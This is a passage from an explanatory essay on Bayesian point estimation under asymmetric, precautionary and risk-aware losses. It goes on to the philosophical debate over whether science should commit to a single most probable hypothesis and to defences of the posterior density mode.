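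because the answer moves away from 0, 1 and 2. It also removes expected loss at the rate $0.15\,e^{10-a}$, because the answer moves towards 10. The two rates are equal at 4.38, which is fairly close to 5, the answer with the smallest maximum error.

Unlike the worst-case estimate, this one still depends on the probabilities. If 10 had a probability of one in a million and the other values kept their relative probabilities, the estimate would fall from 4.38 to 0.85.

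An exponential loss, however, requires the analyst to choose a scale, which sets how large an error must be before it becomes disastrous. If the errors in the example are divided by ten before taking the exponential, the best answer is 1, the posterior median. Dividing them by a very small number brings the answer close to 5. Most problems have no standard scale.

For a normal posterior the choice makes no difference, because every symmetric loss of this kind leads to the centre. The estimate moves only if errors in one direction are worse. In 1975, Hal Varian introduced a loss for that case in a study of real estate assessment. It is called LINEX because it is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other:

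$$L(\theta, a) = e^{c(a-\theta)} - c(a-\theta) - 1.$$

If $c$ is positive, overestimates are worse, and if it is negative, underestimates are. When $c$ is close to zero, the loss is approximately $c^2(a-\theta)^2/2$, which is squared loss again. The best estimate is

$$a = -\frac{1}{c}\log E[e^{-c\theta}],$$

and Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, shows what this means for a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The best value to name is $m - cv/2$.

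The shift is proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples it. Suppose a forecaster expects a river to rise by 3 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and sets $c = -2$ because people could drown if the forecast is too low. The best forecast is 3.25 metres. If the standard deviation were 1 metre, it would be 4 metres. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997) makes the same point about economic series, where the best amount of bias changes as volatility changes over time.

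Zellner concluded that a rational forecaster with an asymmetric loss should be biased, so a persistent bias is not necessarily evidence of irrationality, as economists often assumed. Victor Zarnowitz had found in 1985 that almost all the forecasters he studied underestimated inflation, while they mostly overestimated real growth. LINEX losses with opposite signs of $c$ could explain both errors, but so could plain mistakes, and Zellner accepted that past errors alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

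LINEX loss protects against large errors on one side only. In the four-value example, it gives an estimate of 8.10 if $c = -1$ and 0.66 if $c = 1$. The estimate of 8.10 guards against underestimation but allows an overestimate of 8.10, well above the midpoint's maximum error of 5. More data brings the LINEX and squared-loss estimates closer together. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* (2026) shows that they agree to first order. When the posterior is normal, four times as much data typically halves the posterior standard deviation but divides the difference between the two estimates by four.

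### Precautionary estimates of failure rates

In safety engineering, the dangerous error is usually to underestimate a risk. Norstrøm (1996), in *The Use of Precautionary Loss Functions in Risk Analysis*, objects that squared loss allows an estimated failure rate of zero, which would mean that nobody anticipates any risk. Norstrøm calls a loss precautionary if underestimates are at least as bad as equally large overestimates and the loss becomes infinite as the estimate approaches zero. A simple example is

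$$L(\theta, a) = \frac{(a-\theta)^2}{a}.$$

Its expected value is $a - 2E[\theta] + E[\theta^2]/a$, which is smallest at $a = \sqrt{E[\theta^2]}$. Because $E[\theta^2]$ is the squared mean plus the variance, this estimate is above the mean whenever there is any uncertainty.

This loss penalizes an estimate equally whether it is half the true rate or double it, and the same holds for any other factor, so the loss is less lopsided than it looks. An engineer who already thinks about failure rates in terms of factors might not consider the estimate especially cautious.

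Norstrøm's example is an offshore pump. The posterior for its failure rate is a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 1.31 and a mean of 51.7 failures per million hours. The precautionary estimate is 68.7, or 33% higher, which raises the expected number of failures from 0.45 to 0.60 per year. The density mode and the Wallace-Freeman estimate follow from the same posterior, if the data are counts of failures over a fixed time:

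| Estimate | Failures per million hours | Chance that the true rate is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Density mode | 12.2 | 85% |
| Wallace-Freeman | 32.0 | 58% |
| Posterior mean | 51.7 | 38% |
| Precautionary | 68.7 | 26% |

The choice of estimate matters a great deal here because there is so little data on the pump. A maintenance budget based on the density mode would probably be far too small. But even the precautionary estimate has about a one in four chance of being too low, so it is not a safe upper limit.

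### Limiting the variability of the error

The posterior mean has the smallest average squared error, but the squared error in a particular case can be far from that average. In the four-value example, answering 2.15 gives an average squared error of 11.4, but the squared error is below 5 with probability 0.85 and about 62 otherwise. In *Risk-Aware MMSE Estimation*, Kalogerias, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proposed minimising the average squared error subject to a limit on the variance of the squared error. They preferred this to using the exponential of the squared error, partly because the exponential has an infinite expectation for heavy-tailed distributions, where large errors are most likely.

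The solution has a simple formula. For one unknown with posterior mean $m$, variance $v$ and third central moment $\kappa = E[(\theta-m)^3]$, it is

$$a = m + \frac{\mu\,\kappa}{1 + 2\mu v},$$

where $\mu$ is zero if the limit is loose and grows as the limit tightens. A posterior with a long right tail has a positive $\kappa$, so the estimate moves towards the tail. If $\kappa$ is zero, as it is for a normal posterior, the mean already has both the smallest average squared error and the smallest variance.

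In the four-value example, $\kappa$ is 68.2, and the estimate rises from 2.15 towards 5.13 as $\mu$ grows. An estimate of 5.13 lowers the variance of the squared error by 91%, from 448 to 41, but raises the average squared error by 78%, from 11.4 to 20.3. Kalogerias and colleagues report similar trade-offs in simulations. When they estimated a radio signal of varying strength, they could reduce the variance by almost 60% for a 35% increase in average squared error.

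Koumpis and Kalogerias (2021) proved in *Uncertainty Principles in Risk-Aware Statistical Estimation* that some trade-off of this kind is generally unavoidable. For any estimator, the average squared error times the variance of the squared error is at least a constant that depends on the problem. In the four-value example, this product is at least about 816 for any answer and over 5,000 for the posterior mean.

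Low variance doesn't guarantee small errors, though. The answer 5.13 has a larger maximum error and a larger average error than 5. Its variance is lower partly because it does badly when the truth is 0, which makes the bad result when the truth is 10 stand out less. Variance also penalizes unexpectedly good results, which someone who wants to avoid disasters has no reason to dislike, so CVaR or an exponential loss fits that aim better.

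### Doubts about the model

So far we have assumed that the posterior is correct and considered only how to use it. But it may give the wrong probability of a disaster, and several of these methods also protect against that error.

Koumpis and Kalogerias (2024), in *A Distributionally Robust Estimator that Dominates the Empirical Average*, showed that when the limit on the variance is mild, the estimate also solves a worst-case problem. It minimizes the largest average squared error that could result from changing the probabilities by a limited amount. In the four-value example, this holds for estimates up to about 3.73. An analyst who chooses 3.73 is in effect using squared loss with a probability of 0.34 for the value 10, instead of 0.15.

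Exponential losses have a similar interpretation. Suppose the opponent may choose any distribution $P$ but pays a penalty of $\lambda$ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original distribution $Q$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The worst penalised loss is then

$$\max_P \left\{ E_P[L] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) \right\} = \lambda \log E_Q\!\left[e^{L/\lambda}\right].$$

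Minimising it is the same as trusting $Q$ and using the exponential of the loss. With absolute loss and $\lambda = 1$, the answer in the four-value example is again 4.38, and the opponent has raised the probability of 10 to one half. This makes exponential loss easier to justify, since someone who considers an error of 10 only ten times as bad as an error of 1 may still use it because they doubt the probabilities.

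*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) uses this penalty to study what researchers should do when their statistical model may be wrong. In it, the opponent distorts the distribution of the data, and the researcher considers the worst true parameter value instead of averaging over a prior. The paper assumes that the quantity of interest has a true value even if the model is wrong. That is reasonable for the average effect of a treatment, but less so for a parameter that exists only within the model.

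A researcher can also declare parts of the model trustworthy. In the paper's main example, two teams run an experiment, and the researcher trusts the first team's work more than the second's, so the opponent must leave certain averages from the first team's data unchanged.

Andrews and colleagues prove that, for large samples and squared loss, maximum likelihood remains optimal if the researcher trusts no part of the model, or trusts only the expected values of those averages. Maximum likelihood is also the usual choice for a researcher with no doubts about the model. It remains optimal under these doubts because the estimation error is approximately normal in large samples and the exponential of a symmetric loss is also symmetric, so a cautious researcher has no reason to move the estimate in any direction.

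If the researcher also trusts the variability of the averages, the best estimate becomes a compromise between maximum likelihood and an estimate based on the trusted data, and it depends on $\lambda$. Few researchers could name a value for $\lambda$, so the paper evaluates rules meant to do fairly well for all values. In an example where the trusted estimate has twice the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate, simple rules have a penalised loss at most about 50% above the best possible, over a wide range of $\lambda$. These rules avoid the need to choose $\lambda$, but the increase in loss can be considerable. The theorem also gives little guidance for small samples with skewed posteriors, like the pump's, where caution makes the most difference.

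### Two meanings of risk aversion

If someone is risk-averse in the economist's sense, Brand's subjective loss $T(t)$ curves upwards with the objective loss $t$, as $e^t$ does. Such a person would rather lose 1 for sure than toss a coin to lose either nothing or 2.

If the tolerance is 1 or less, Brand's error-intolerant person instead takes the coin toss, which economists would call risk-loving. The certain loss of 1 is already as bad as any loss can be, while the toss offers an even chance of losing nothing. No attitude function with an error limit can curve upwards all the way, because it must eventually flatten. In the 2024 paper, Brand replaced the 2018 name, risk-averse estimation, but kept "risk averse" as a keyword.

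The difference is more alarming with larger stakes. Consider two gambles:

- The first has a loss of 0 with probability 0.50 and a loss of 1 with probability 0.50.
- The second has a loss of 0 with probability 0.51 and a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.49.

With a tolerance of 1 or less, and subjective losses scaled from 0 to 1, the expected subjective loss is 0.50 for the first gamble and 0.49 for the second. The error-intolerant person chooses the second, accepting a 49% chance of disaster to raise the chance of being exactly right by one percentage point. Anyone risk-averse in the economist's sense would choose the first.

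The same thing can happen in estimation. Suppose a quantity is 0 with probability 0.34, 1 with probability 0.30 and 100 with probability 0.36. The MAP estimate is 100, which is off by at least 99 with probability 0.64. Estimating 0 instead reduces the probability of an error that large to 0.36 and lowers the chance of being exactly right by only two percentage points.

If only one answer is right, as Brand assumes, limiting the size of the error achieves nothing. For example, if the code to a combination lock is one of two candidates, setting the lock halfway between them halves the largest possible error but will certainly fail to open it.

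A useful test is whether the person would benefit at all from making a large error small. The owner of the pump would, but the person at the lock would not. If the loss in the example with 0, 1 and 100 equals the size of the error up to a cap and is constant beyond it, the MAP estimate of 100 is better than 0 only when the cap is below about 1.07. Someone who minds an error of 2 even slightly more than an error of 1 should check the losses before answering 100.

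## Whether scientific inference needs a single answer

Brand's main example of someone who needs exactly the right answer is a scientist choosing between theories. The case for using the MAP estimate in science depends heavily on describing scientists this way. If they can publish probabilities for several theories, they may not have to choose one.

### The case for committing to one theory

Wallace and Freeman (1987), in *Estimation and Inference by Compact Coding*, presented their estimate as part of a general procedure for choosing a model together with its parameter values. In a passage Brand quotes, they asked whether people would accept a physicist offering a weighted mixture of infinitely many conflicting theories of electromagnetism instead of a single theory. Brand thinks not, and holds that science aims to decide on one theory. A single theory is also simpler to present and makes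 later decisions easier.

Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, make the more modest claim that science has several legitimate goals, and that finding the most probable theory is at least comparable in importance to making accurate predictions. They are replying to the philosopher Malcolm Forster, whom they accuse of defending predictive accuracy as the only goal.

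Consistency is probably the best reason to commit to one theory. Suppose there are three theories of how a drug works, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Under the first, the drug acts on proteins A and B but not C; under the second, on A and C but not B; and under the third, on B and C but not A. The probability that the drug acts on A is 0.7, on B 0.7 and on C 0.6. A researcher who judged each protein separately would conclude that the drug acts on all three, which all three theories rule out. Committing to the first theory avoids this inconsistency.

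But publishing the probabilities of all three theories also avoids it. The example supports the MAP estimate only if someone needs one complete account of the drug, for instance to build a working model of the cell.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on acceptance

Philosophers of science debated this in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) assumed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when it is probable enough, and Rudner argued that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable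 chain reaction.

As with the false alarm and the overlooked illness, the required probability depends on how bad one mistake is compared with the other. If wrongly accepting the hypothesis has loss $A$ and wrongly rejecting it has loss $R$, accepting it is better when its probability is above $A/(A+R)$. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If wrongly accepting the hypothesis is 999 times as bad, as it might be for the drug, the threshold is 0.999. The MAP rule does not depend on $A$ or $R$, so it applies the same threshold to drugs and belt buckles.

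Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values*, uses Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner's argument has long been part of debates about whether science can be free of values. The philosopher Bright points out that this argument and another common one against value-free science both rely on the premise that researchers must decide what to accept or assert. The other argument starts from cases where the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

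Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected that premise. Suppose a physician wants to give a batch of polio vaccine to children and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. A 0.99 probability that the batch contains no live virus could be enough for the monkeys but not for the children. Whether a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. The problem is worse for a general scientific law, which people may use in countless decisions that nobody has thought of yet. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should supply the probability and let each user decide what to do.

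A person can act on a hypothesis without treating it as certain. In Jeffrey's example, a skater must either go out on a frozen lake or stay off it, and can't arrange to fall in only part way if the ice breaks. The skater can still weigh the pleasure of skating against the unpleasantness of a soaking, given how likely the ice is to hold.

Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of probability, which would be hard to use in practice. It is also unlike ordinary science, since books on electrodynamics simply list Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. Wallace and Freeman make much the same point with their question about electromagnetism, but it is weaker than it seems. Maxwell's equations have no serious rival for the everyday phenomena that engineers use them for, so a mixture of theories would give them nearly all the weight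 and would hardly differ from the equations alone. The harder cases are those where several theories are still plausible, because a textbook that stated only one would leave out the uncertainty about which is right.

Rudner had also anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability $p$ accepts a second hypothesis, that the first has probability $p$, and that accepting it also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious.

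*The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson, 2006) recounts an argument by Levi, a philosopher, that helps Jeffrey's case. Suppose someone is certain that the objective chance of an event is either 0.4 or 0.6, and thinks the two equally likely. Their degree of belief in the event is then 0.5, yet they are certain that its objective chance is not 0.5. Having a degree of belief is therefore different from accepting a hypothesis about an objective chance.

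Jeffrey's advice doesn't get rid of acceptance. Before anyone can calculate a posterior, somebody has to record the data and choose a model. Douglas takes her cases from research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. A pathologist who records a tumour on a slide of rat liver has accepted a small hypothesis, and the statistician who receives the count usually can't undo that. The advice is therefore easier to follow at the end of an investigation than at the beginning.

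### Averaging over the hypotheses

Bayesian model averaging puts Jeffrey's advice into practice. Instead of choosing one model, the statistician calculates what each model predicts and weights the predictions by the models' posterior probabilities. If the models are $M_1, M_2, \dots$ and $x$ is the data so far, the probability of a future observation $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(y \mid M_k, x)\,P(M_k \mid x).$$

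The drawer of coins shows how much this can matter. After one head, the probabilities were 0.32 for a fair coin, 0.39 for a 60% coin and 0.29 for the 90% coin. The forecasts for further tosses of the same coin are:

| Method | Next toss is heads | Next ten tosses are all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the most probable coin | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Assume a coin with the average chance of heads | 0.65 | 0.014 |
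| Average over the three coins | 0.65 | 0.104 |

The methods nearly agree for a single toss. For ten tosses, assuming the coin is the 60% one would underestimate the probability by a factor of 17, because almost all of that probability comes from the possibility that the coin is the 90% one.

The second and third rows also show what is wrong with Wallace and Freeman's question. Averaging over models leaves each model intact, with its own predictions, and the weights describe the scientist's uncertainty about which one is true. It does not mean proposing a compromise theory, such as a coin with a 65% chance of heads. A scientist can reasonably use the mixture for a forecast, but would be confused to offer it as an explanation of electromagnetic fields.

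Averaging has drawbacks. It requires calculations for every model and doesn't give the reader a single mechanism to think about. It also depends on the models' prior probabilities, and Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, argues that rational people can differ about these because they differ in their attitudes to the risk of error. Suppose the evidence is three times as probable under a second theory as under a first. A scientist who started with equal probabilities now gives the second theory 0.75. A colleague who was more willing to risk error and started with 0.8 on the first theory still gives it 0.57, so they disagree about which theory is more probable. If Pettigrew is right, the probabilities scientists report still depend on their attitudes to error. But the MAP estimate uses the same priors, so this dependence is no reason to prefer it to averaging.

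### Truth, information and suspended judgement

Levi thought that both Rudner and Jeffrey tied acceptance too closely to action. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), he tentatively concluded that scientists can use standard statistical methods without treating accepting a hypothesis as a decision to act on it. On this view, they can accept a hypothesis for purely scientific reasons, whatever the veterinarian or the physician does with it.

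There are reasons for and against requiring a single answer. A review of Pettigrew's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2025) traces this conflict to William James, who held that knowing the truth and avoiding error are separate aims. Someone who believes nothing makes no errors but learns nothing.

Levi turned this into a decision rule in his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*. Suppose that exactly one of $n$ hypotheses is true. A scientist may accept any statement of the form "the truth is one of these". The statement earns 1 point if it is true and none if it is false. It also earns $q$ times the fraction of the hypotheses that it rules out, where $q$ measures the scientist's boldness and is above 0 but no higher than 1. (This limit ensures that a true statement always scores more than a false one, however informative the false one is.)

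Ruling out a hypothesis with probability $p$ therefore lowers the expected score by $p$, because the statement is less likely to be true, and raises it by $q/n$, because the statement is more informative. The best policy is to rule out every hypothesis whose probability is below $q/n$ and suspend judgement between the rest. Even at the greatest boldness, $q = 1$, this often leaves more than one:

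| Example | Threshold | What Levi's rule accepts |
|---|---|---|
| One or two electrons | 0.50 | One electron |
| Four possible values | 0.25 | The value is 0 or 1 |
| Genes in the tumour problem | 0.17 | There are 2, 3 or 4 genes |

In the electron example, a scientist with a boldness above 0.2 rules out two electrons. In the four-value example, a scientist with a boldness of 0.6 or less rules out nothing.

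Like Brand, Levi gives a wrong answer no credit for being close to the truth, but his rule allows less specific answers. Olsson describes the option of suspending judgement as central to Levi's thought, partly because it gives two scientists with rival theories common ground from which to investigate together. So one can agree that scientists accept hypotheses, and that only truth and information matter, without concluding that they should always name the most probable hypothesis.

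Awkwardly, the rule's answer depends on how the scientist divides up the possibilities. In the four-value example, suppose the scientist merges 2 and 10 into a single hypothesis, "2 or more", with probability 0.35. With three hypotheses, the threshold is 0.33, so the rule accepts "0, or 2 or more" and rejects 1, which it had kept before. Levi can reply that the division depends on the question the scientist is asking, but two scientists with the same posterior may still rule out different values.

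The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a scheme in which a true belief has a positive value, $R$, and a false one has a negative value, written here as $-W$. If suspending judgement has zero value, believing a hypothesis is better than suspending judgement when its probability is above $W/(R+W)$. When $W$ equals $R$, this threshold is 0.5, so the most probable hypothesis in the electron example passes at 0.90, while the one in the four-value example fails at 0.40.

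### Three scientific tasks

Identifying a particle or a pathogen comes closest to Brand's description of science. The bacterium in a sample belongs to one species, the list of candidates is often short, and two species can't be averaged. If the evidence is strong, a laboratory can sensibly report one name. But a doctor who has to start treatment before the evidence is strong may prefer an antibiotic that works against several candidates, and needs their probabilities to choose it.

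Particle physicists also require more than a most probable explanation of their data before they claim a discovery. By convention, they keep looking until they find a signal so strong that background processes alone would produce one at least as strong no more than about once in 3.5 million experiments. This is a demanding version of Rudner's threshold, though it applies to the probability of the data, not of the hypothesis.

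Choosing between rival mechanisms only partly requires a single answer. A weighted average of two mechanisms explains nothing, so a scientist has to work out each one as a coherent account. But to plan the next experiment, the scientist must still consider at least two of them possible, because the useful experiments are those for which the mechanisms predict different results. A scientist who had really committed to one mechanism would have no reason to run such experiments. Both mechanisms may also operate at once, so their combination should be considered as a separate hypothesis.

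The premise that every error is costly fits least well when scientists measure a constant. A value that is wrong in the eighth decimal place is nearly always as useful as the right one, and physicists publish an uncertainty along with the estimate. For example, the international committee CODATA recommends a value of $6.67430 \times 10^{-11}$ for the gravitational constant in SI units, with an uncertainty of $0.00015 \times 10^{-11}$.

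Later researchers need the uncertainty as well as the estimate. If one laboratory measures a quantity as 10.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1 and another gets 10.4 with an uncertainty of 0.3, the usual way to combine them gives the first result nine times the weight of the second, for an estimate of 10.04. Someone with only the two point estimates would have no reason to weight them differently and would average them to get 10.2.

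### If every model is an approximation

The statistician George Box said that all models are wrong but some are useful. If that is literally true, no model has a positive probability of being exactly right, so Brand's theorem about the MAP estimate doesn't apply, because it requires at least one hypothesis with positive probability. Picking the "most probable" model would then mean choosing among hypotheses that are all certainly false.

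Defenders of the MAP estimate can reply that many scientific hypotheses are not models in this sense. The claim that an experiment released one electron, or that a patient has a certain infection, can be exactly true even though the model used to evaluate it is only approximate. In such cases the true answer is among the hypotheses being compared, but the approximate model still affects their probabilities. A physicist who underestimates an instrument's noise, for example, might report a probability of 0.9 where a better model would give 0.6.

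A defender can treat a theory that really is an approximation as standing for all the possibilities close to it. Brand says something similar about continuous quantities, where the aim is to maximise the probability that an estimate is "essentially" correct. Dowe and colleagues describe how strict message-length inference replaces a continuous problem with a similar discrete one. For 100 trials with an unknown chance of success and a uniform prior, the method allows only ten estimates, and any result from 33 to 49 successes leads to the same one, 0.41. The chosen estimate is then the MAP estimate for the discrete problem.

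A theory that stands for a neighbourhood of similar theories can have a positive probability, but that probability depends partly on the neighbourhood's size. A vague theory covers more possibilities than a precise one and can be more probable for that reason alone. Message-length theory has a rule for drawing the neighbourhoods' boundaries, but scientists rarely have an agreed measure of how close two rival theories of, say, a disease are.

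A defender can also interpret the probabilities as conditional, so that a 90% probability means 90% if one of the listed models is true. The MAP estimate is then the best candidate on the list, which may be all that anyone wants, but it can still fit the data poorly. Suppose the coin from the drawer is an unlisted one that lands heads 75% of the time, and 200 tosses give 150 heads. The posterior probability of a 60% coin is then 99.99%. But a 60% coin would give about 120 heads, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 150 heads is more than four standard deviations above the expected number.

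Box (1982) argued that science needs two kinds of inference for this reason, estimation and criticism, which scientists alternate between. He thought that Bayes' theorem completely solved estimation, but that checks of how well a model fits the data seemed to need another justification. In the coin example, a scientist who only compared the listed hypotheses would be almost certain of a false one, while a simple check would show that the list was incomplete.

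Model averaging doesn't solve this problem either, because it would give the 60% coin 99.99% of the weight and predict heads with probability 0.60. A forecaster who ignored the posterior and gave the 60% and 90% coins equal weight on every toss would predict heads with probability 0.75, which is exactly right. This may help to explain a pattern in machine learning. *Peirce in the Machine* (Rushing 2025) discusses how mixture of experts, a method that combines the predictions of specialised models, often outperforms Bayesian methods despite their stronger theoretical guarantees. The paper attributes this to the wider range of functions that such mixtures can represent. So when all the models are wrong, good predictions may require combining them in ways that their posterior probabilities wouldn't suggest.

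### When a single most probable answer makes sense

The arguments on both sides suggest five conditions that favour a MAP-type estimate in science:

- There is a short list of distinct hypotheses. Levi's rule gave different answers when 2 and 10 became one hypothesis, and the most probable theory can change in the same way. This is less of a danger when the possibilities divide naturally, as species of bacteria do.
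- The truth is probably on the list. Box's case for criticism supports this condition, and the 75% coin shows what can happen without it. A scientist should check how well the leading hypothesis fits the data before naming it.
- Near misses earn no credit, and no wrong answer is much worse than another. Brand's theorem depends on this. It is usually false for physical constants, and Rudner's drug example shows how badly it can fail when a hypothesis has practical consequences.
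- Later work has to rest on one consistent hypothesis. The example of the three proteins supports this condition, and if it doesn't hold, Jeffrey's argument for reporting all the probabilities is hard to answer. It isn't enough that later work uses the estimate. Brand mentions a 2016 study by Webb and Petitjean in which the Wallace-Freeman estimate did worse than other methods at a task made up of a series of inferences, and explains that success there meant the best fit for later inferences, not the most plausible truth.
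- The leading hypothesis has a substantial probability. This follows from the values of true and false beliefs, and from James's point that someone can avoid error by not believing anything. It matters only when suspending judgement is possible.

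## Whether the mode of a density minimises a sensible loss

Software that reports a "MAP estimate" for a continuous quantity usually reports the density mode, which Brand's theorem about the most probable hypothesis does not cover. There are two other arguments for the density mode. The older one derives it from zero-one loss with a very small tolerance. The newer one, from research on image reconstruction, constructs a loss that the mode minimises exactly.

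### The textbook argument and its gap

If an answer counts as correct when it is within a distance $r$ of the truth, the best answer is the centre of the most probable interval of half-width $r$. The average density in an interval is its probability divided by $2r$. As $r$ shrinks, the average density around a point approaches the density at that point, so many textbooks conclude that the best answer approaches the point where the density is highest.

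Bassett and Deride accept the premise, with exceptions too rare to matter, but show that the conclusion does not follow. The average may approach the density more slowly at some points than at others. If it is slow at the mode, there may be a better estimate than the mode for every $r$, at a different point each time.

Their counterexample has a sharp peak at zero, where the density is $1-\sqrt{2|\theta|}$ for $\theta$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. It also has a plateau beginning at each positive whole number $n$, with height $1-2^{-n}$, a width of about $2^{-n}$ and very steep sides. The density is 1 at zero, while the plateau heights are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, always below 1, so the only density mode is 0. The peak has a probability of 1/3, and the plateaus together have the remaining 2/3.

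A window of half-width 1/8 around zero contains a probability of 0.167, because the density is 1 in the centre but only 1/2 at the edges. On the second plateau the density never exceeds 3/4, but it stays there across almost the whole window, which contains at least 0.176. Narrower windows give the same result on later plateaus:

| Half-width of window | Probability around 0 | Probability on the best plateau | Best answer |
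|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.167 | at least 0.176 | 2.12 |
| 1/32 | 0.0521 | at least 0.0584 | 4.03 |
| 1/128 | 0.0143 | at least 0.0154 | 6.01 |

If the window has total width $w$, it contains probability $w(1-\tfrac23\sqrt w)$ at the peak and roughly $w(1-w)$ on a plateau of about the same width. For small $w$, $\sqrt w$ is much larger than $w$, so the probability at the peak falls further short of $w$. At every width below 1/9, some plateau contains more probability than the peak, and the best estimate moves towards infinity as the window shrinks.

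Although the best answer in the counterexample can be very far from the mode at 0, naming 0 is not much worse. At a half-width of 1/8, 0 has about 90% of the best answer's chance of success, and at 1/2048 it has 98%. Bassett and Deride prove that if the density has a finite maximum, a density mode is always the limit of answers that are nearly the best.

### When the limit is the mode

Bassett and Deride also give a condition under which the textbook claim is true. For some level, the region where the density exceeds that level must be bounded and contain at least a small interval or ball. The best answers then approach a mode of the density, or several in turn if there is a tie. The counterexample fails this condition because the region above any level below 1 includes infinitely many plateaus and is therefore unbounded, and the density never exceeds 1.

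Log-concave densities, those whose logarithm is a concave function, meet the condition. For such a density, the region above any level is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the level is low enough, the region contains a small ball. If the region also contained points arbitrarily far away, it would include everything between them and the ball, and its volume would be infinite. Since the density exceeds the level throughout the region, the total probability would be infinite too, which is impossible.

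Any continuous density that falls to zero far from the centre also meets the condition. This includes the normal and Student distributions and most other posteriors found in practice, so the textbooks' claim holds for most of their examples, though not in general. Their argument still assumes a window of fixed width on one scale, and using a different scale gives a different mode.

### Comparing two answers at a time

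Brand avoids the gap by comparing two fixed answers as the tolerance shrinks. This comparison works if the average density around each answer approaches the density at that answer.

Compare 0 with 4.03, the centre of the fourth plateau. The plateau wins at a half-width of 1/32, but its density is only 15/16. Once the window is less than about 0.009 wide, the average density around 0 is higher than that, and it stays higher as the window shrinks further. Every other plateau also loses to 0 eventually, though later ones need narrower windows. Under Brand's definition, each plateau is therefore inferior to 0, and nothing is better than 0 at every low tolerance. (Brand's theorem assumes a smoother density than this one, but smooth densities with the same behaviour exist.)

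However, this doesn't help a person with a particular tolerance. For each rival estimate there is a tolerance below which 0 is better, but no tolerance below which 0 is better than every rival at once. Someone who needs to be within 1/32 of the truth should name 4.03. Brand's earlier definition, which took the limit of the best answers, would give no estimate for this density. The newer definition keeps 0 by imposing a weaker condition, which is reasonable here only because 0 is nearly as good as the best answer.

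### A loss that the mode minimises exactly

The second argument uses a Bregman loss, which requires no tolerance. The loss is like those that lead to the posterior mean, but with the truth and the estimate swapped. For a suitable choice of the convex function $\phi$, the estimate that minimises the expected loss is the mode.

Write a log-concave posterior density as $p(\theta) = e^{-\phi(\theta)}/Z$, where $\phi$ is convex and $Z$ is a constant. The loss from naming $a$ when the truth is $\theta$ is

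$$D_\phi(a,\theta) = \phi(a) - \phi(\theta) - \phi'(\theta)(a-\theta).$$

When we average this over the posterior, the only parts that depend on $a$ are $\phi(a)$ and $-a\,E[\phi'(\theta)]$. The slope of the density is $p'(\theta) = -\phi'(\theta)\,p(\theta)$, so

$$E[\phi'(\theta)] = \int \phi'(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta = -\int p'(\theta)\,d\theta = 0,$$

provided that the density falls to zero at both ends. The expected loss is therefore $\phi(a)$ plus a constant. It is smallest where $\phi$ is smallest, which is where the density is highest.

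Burger and Lucka (2014), in *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors*, proved a result of this kind for problems where the data are a linear function of the unknowns plus normally distributed noise. Pereyra (2019), in *Revisiting maximum-a-posteriori estimation in log-concave models*, extended it to smooth, strongly log-concave posteriors. Pereyra also showed that the loss is the natural counterpart of squared distance in a geometry where the second derivatives of $\phi$ set the local scale. For a normal posterior, $\phi$ is quadratic, so swapping the truth and the estimate doesn't change the loss, and the mode equals the mean.

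In the infection example, where one person out of ten tested positive, the posterior density is proportional to $p(1-p)^9$ and the two versions of the loss give:

| Estimate | Expected loss $D_\phi(a,\theta)$ | Expected loss with the arguments exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 (density mode) | 0.513 | 0.487 |
| 0.167 (posterior mean) | 0.695 | 0.305 |

Each estimate is best under its own version of the loss. The loss is not symmetric. For example, under the mode's version, if the true rate is 0.1, an estimate of 0.05 has a loss of 0.21 and an estimate of 0.15 has a loss of 0.11.

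The argument can fail without the condition on the ends of the range. If nobody out of ten had tested positive, the density would be proportional to $(1-p)^{10}$, which is highest at $p=0$ instead of falling to zero there. The mode would be 0 and the mean 0.083, but the expected $D_\phi(a,\theta)$ would be smallest at 0.091, which is farther from the mode than the mean is. Pereyra notes this problem for quantities restricted to a limited range. The argument also fails for heavy-tailed posteriors, such as the Student distribution, because $\phi$ is then not convex and the "loss" can be negative.

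This defence has little in common with Brand's. Under a Bregman loss, near misses earn some credit, and large errors are usually worse than small ones. The defence justifies the mode as a compromise between the possible truths, but error-intolerant estimation is meant to avoid such compromises. Anyone who thinks all errors are equally bad therefore can't appeal to it.

### A bound on the error

Pereyra proved that if the arguments of the loss are swapped, the expected loss of the mean is at most that of the mode, which is at most $n$, the number of unknowns (pixels, in an image).

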